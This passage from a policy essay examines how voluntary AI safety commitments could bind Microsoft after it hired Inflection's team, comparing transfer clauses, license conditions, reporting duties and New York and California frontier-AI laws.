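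| A duty to report the loss of a safety team or an exit from frontier models | Inflection's loss of staff, and its change of direction that November | Everything Microsoft did |
| A public undertaking by the hiring company | Whatever Microsoft chose to adopt | Whatever it left out |
| Merger conditions or a statutory duty on developers | Almost nothing | A deal that did not harm competition, and models below the legal thresholds |

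### A clause that binds the recipient

The closest precedent comes from patents. Companies that help write a technical standard often own patents that every product following the standard must use. They promise to license these patents on fair terms, but a later owner may not consider itself bound. The US National Academies describe how National Semiconductor, to encourage a standards body to choose its Ethernet technology, offered to license it to anyone for a set fee of $1,000. A later owner demanded more, and the FTC had to bring a case, which was settled in 2008, to restore the original offer.

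To prevent such disputes, ETSI (2022), the European telecommunications standards institute, treats a licensing promise as a burden on the patent that binds every later owner. Courts in some countries may not accept this, so ETSI also requires a seller to write the promise into the sale documents and make the buyer do the same in any later sale. If the seller leaves it out, ETSI still considers the new owner bound. Patent holders agree to these terms when they sign ETSI's declaration form. An older version of the policy asked sellers only to make "reasonable efforts to notify" the buyer.

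ETSI's wording would have needed changes to work for Inflection. It applies when a company transfers ownership, but Inflection kept ownership of its technology. ETSI also excludes trade secrets and confidential information from its definition of intellectual property, so the rule does not cover what a team knows. A version for AI companies would also have to apply to licenses and hiring.

The following clause is an illustration only. No government or company has proposed it.

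> If a signatory obtains a copy of another signatory's model weights, or hires more than half of the other's technical and safety staff within twelve months, it takes on all the other's published safety promises. Those promises apply to the models it obtained and to any model developed from them or trained on their outputs. For three years, they also apply to any model or product that the people it hired lead or mainly develop. A signatory may not license its model weights, waive claims over the hiring of its staff, or help its staff move unless the recipient has publicly accepted these terms.

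If the promises had followed Inflection's people to Microsoft, they would have applied to MAI-1-preview, which a division led by Suleyman released 17 months after the deal. Inflection had promised safety documentation with each new model, and Microsoft does not appear to have published any for MAI-1-preview. Microsoft would also have needed an independent safety team with the power to delay the division's launches.

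The clause is probably too broad, however. Suleyman runs all of Microsoft AI, so Inflection's promises would have covered every product in the division, including some that had nothing to do with Inflection. Removing the words "lead or" would fix this, but then outsiders would need to know who built each model, and Microsoft does not publish that.

### Three hard cases

The clause depends on how many people moved, so it would apply even if all 70 or so of Inflection's employees had resigned one by one. Microsoft told the CMA that something like this had happened, since each person decided individually.

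A fixed threshold is easy to avoid, though. A company could hire a third of the staff and wait more than a year before hiring another third, or two companies could each take a third at the same time. A few people may also matter more than their share of the staff, as when Google rehired Character.AI's founders. A start-up with four engineers would trigger the clause by losing three of them to the same signatory, so the clause would need a minimum of perhaps 20 people. The CMA's test of whether a business activity continued under the new employer would handle these cases better, but the White House gave nobody the job of applying such a test.

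A license to an outdated model is harder to deal with. Microsoft received rights to Inflection's technology "as at the date of the agreement", according to the CMA. Inflection-2.5 was 12 days old when the companies announced the deal, but such models lose their value quickly. If the promises had applied only to that model and its descendants, Microsoft could have met them by leaving it unused, so the clause also follows the staff.

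The last case is a team that takes no models and rebuilds from know-how. Copying through a model's outputs can be defined, as in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, which describes "knowledge distillation" as using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. But engineers who remember which data and training methods worked need neither the old model nor its outputs, and nobody can tell from a finished model where its developers learned their methods.

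The clause avoids that problem by covering the team's work for three years, whatever that work is based on. It would still fail if the team founded a new company or joined one that had not signed the commitments. Inflection could then have refused to license its models or to waive its legal claims, but it could not have stopped anyone from leaving.

### A condition in the license

Inflection could have added safety terms to its license without any change to the White House text. It had some bargaining power, because Microsoft wanted the license and the waiver before it hired anyone.

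The form of such a term matters because US courts distinguish between a condition of a copyright license and an ordinary promise in it. A licensee that breaks a condition may be infringing copyright, so the owner can ask a court to stop the use, whereas breaking a promise usually leads only to damages. A federal appeals court applied this distinction to open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Copyright may not protect model weights, so Inflection would also have had to rely on contract and trade secret law.

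Some AI licenses already pass conditions from one user to the next. BigScience, the research project that released the language model BLOOM in 2022, requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to impose the same restrictions on recipients. Its definition of a derivative includes models trained on BLOOM's outputs to perform similarly. But these restrictions only forbid harmful uses. Inflection would have needed terms that required Microsoft to take steps such as testing a model before release and publishing the results.

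Such a condition could have covered much more than Inflection-2.5. The license also protected the former Inflection team's use of Inflection's know-how, so Inflection could have allowed that use only in products that met its safety promises. The condition might then have applied to parts of Copilot that ran on OpenAI's models. Microsoft would have replied that much of what the team knew was general skill, which no employer owns, and the two companies would have had to argue over which ideas in Copilot came from Inflection.

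Enforcement would have been the main weakness, since Inflection relied on Microsoft for credit and engineering help. The license could have given an independent body the right to inspect Microsoft's testing and enforce the condition. But Inflection had little reason to insist on this. The license reportedly brought in $620 million, some of which was going to investors, and every restriction would have made it less valuable to Microsoft.

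### A duty to report

The White House commitments could have required signatories to report within 30 days if they lost most of their safety staff or stopped building frontier models. This would have needed no cooperation from Microsoft. If the safety team left with almost everyone else, Inflection's first report would have been due by 18 April 2024, 30 days after the announcement. A second would have been due after Inflection said in November that it had stopped competing to build next-generation models.

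A useful report would cover how many safety staff remained, who could now delay a launch, and which promises the company could no longer keep. Inflection gave none of this information when it announced the deal or when it replied to the Brennan Center ten months later. Such a report would have given Wang and colleagues good reason not to credit Inflection for a safety team it had described in October 2023. Governments would also have known about the losses before they accepted Inflection's signature at Seoul in May.

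The duty would need a precise trigger, such as losing half of the safety staff within six months for any reason. This trigger would also cover a company that dissolves its safety team without a deal. A vaguer trigger would let the company decide that a few remaining people still counted as a team.

New York will soon introduce a similar duty, but its triggers don't fit this kind of deal. From 1 January 2027, large developers of frontier models must file a disclosure statement with a new state office. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires them to renew it every two years, when ownership of a frontier model changes, or when the reported information changes materially. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. A non-exclusive license does not change who owns a model, and the statement does not cover safety staff, so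 a deal like Inflection's could go ahead without a new filing unless one of the named contacts left.

New York could improve this without passing another law. The final text of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could use that power to ask for notice when a safety team leaves. Inflection would still have been exempt, because these filings apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

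### An undertaking by the hiring company

In March 2024, Microsoft could have published a list of Inflection's promises and marked each one as adopted, replaced or rejected. This would have made it easier to hold Microsoft to account under deception law, because the FTC could have compared the company's conduct with what it had published, as it could with Facebook's statements about WhatsApp.

US drug regulation requires something very similar. When a company takes over another's application to market a drug, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Change in ownership of an application* (2013) requires the new owner to commit in writing to the "agreements, promises, and conditions" that the former owner made in the application. The new owner must also state that it has a complete copy of the approved application, including the required records, or request one from the Food and Drug Administration.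 FindLaw's later copy has the same wording.

The requirement for records would be worth copying, because a company that promises to continue another's safety work needs the other company's records of test results, incidents and known weaknesses. Microsoft has not said whether it received these from Inflection.

The drug rule works because the FDA already has the original promises on file, and a company cannot lawfully sell the drug without an approved application. AI companies need no such approval to release a chatbot, so Microsoft had no reason to ask anyone's permission to drop Inflection's promises. The rule also depends on a full transfer of rights, which did not happen here.

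Without a legal requirement, a hiring company would probably adopt the promises it was already keeping and leave out the expensive ones. Microsoft might have agreed to red-teaming but not to a safety team that could delay Copilot. Even an incomplete list would have been more informative than none. Anthropic already keeps a public page showing what it has done on each of its voluntary commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that page as a model for other companies. Microsoft could have used the same format for the promises of the team it hired.

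### Merger conditions and statutory duties

Merger review would have been a poor way to preserve the promises. The CMA had jurisdiction but found no competition problem that called for conditions, and its decision came more than five months after the team had moved. UK ministers can intervene in mergers on a few public-interest grounds, such as media plurality and financial stability, but AI safety is not one of them. A government that wanted safety conditions would have to add safety as a ground for review and require companies to wait for approval before hiring another company's team.

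A statutory duty is more promising because it can apply to whoever builds a model, wherever the developers used to work. New York has tried two versions. Under the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025, a company that received the full intellectual property rights in a frontier model also took on the developer's legal duties, but only if the seller kept none of those rights.

That exception would have defeated the rule in Inflection's case. Inflection kept ownership and granted a non-exclusive license, so it would have remained the responsible developer after losing nearly everyone who could do the work. Any seller could have produced the same result by keeping a minor right. Inflection's models were also too small for the law, which generally covered only those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2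 with about 10^25 operations.

The transfer rule never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement bill in March 2026 that leaves it out. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the earlier bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She was criticizing the bill in general, not the transfer rule in particular.

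The final version places duties on whoever trained or began training a frontier model. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer in the same way, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). This definition works well when a team changes employers. If Microsoft AI trains a model above the threshold, Microsoft has the same duties whether it hired the developers from Inflection or from a university. But a company that acquires a finished frontier model without training one does not seem to meet the definition.

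New York can also fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This makes a company's promises legally binding, but only on that company, so Microsoft would have to follow its own framework, not Inflection's.

### Objections

The most serious objection to a clause that follows staff is that people should be free to change jobs. California, where Inflection is based, voids non-compete agreements with few exceptions. Microsoft made a related point to the CMA, calling the hiring of a competitor's employees "an important aspect of a free and competitive labour market". Some companies may decide not to hire a team if doing so means taking on its old employer's promises.

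The sample clause places no restriction on employees, and one engineer leaving a company of 70 would not trigger it. Writing safety documents for a few models would also have cost Microsoft little compared with the $650 million it reportedly paid. The objection is much stronger against the part that bars a signatory from helping its staff move. A start-up could use that rule to keep people who want to leave, and competitors that agree to limit hiring can break antitrust law. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google and several other companies over agreements not to recruit one another's employees. A cautious drafter would remove that part and rely on the recipient's own signature.

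Companies might also refuse to sign, since, as Wang and colleagues note, they are free to decline voluntary measures. A start-up's investors would worry that the clause made the company harder to sell, and a large company would not want to inherit promises it had no part in writing. The clause could also discourage start-ups from promising more than the shared minimum, because doing so would make them less attractive partners.

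ETSI's experience shows that an industry can accept stricter transfer rules over time, but patent owners benefit in return because a standard creates demand for their technology. The White House offered its signatories mostly good publicity. A workable compromise would let the hiring company reject individual promises if it publicly announced and explained each rejection within 30 days. That would protect less than the sample clause, but a company like Microsoft would be more likely to sign it.

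For the largest models, safety laws make such clauses mostly unnecessary. A legal duty on the developer is simpler than tracing promises from one company to another, and a state can enforce it. The White House intended the commitments to last only until regulation covered the same issues.

But the laws do not cover most of what Inflection had promised. New York's framework requirement concerns catastrophic risks, which the state defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The risk that a companion chatbot makes its users lonelier would not qualify. MAI-1-preview and MAI-Thinking-1 also probably fall below the computing threshold.

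The state laws may not last in their present form either. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's law as in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal standard. If Congress overrides the state laws with a standard that also covers only catastrophic risks, promises like Inflection's to research personal AI will still depend on what companies agree to in writing.
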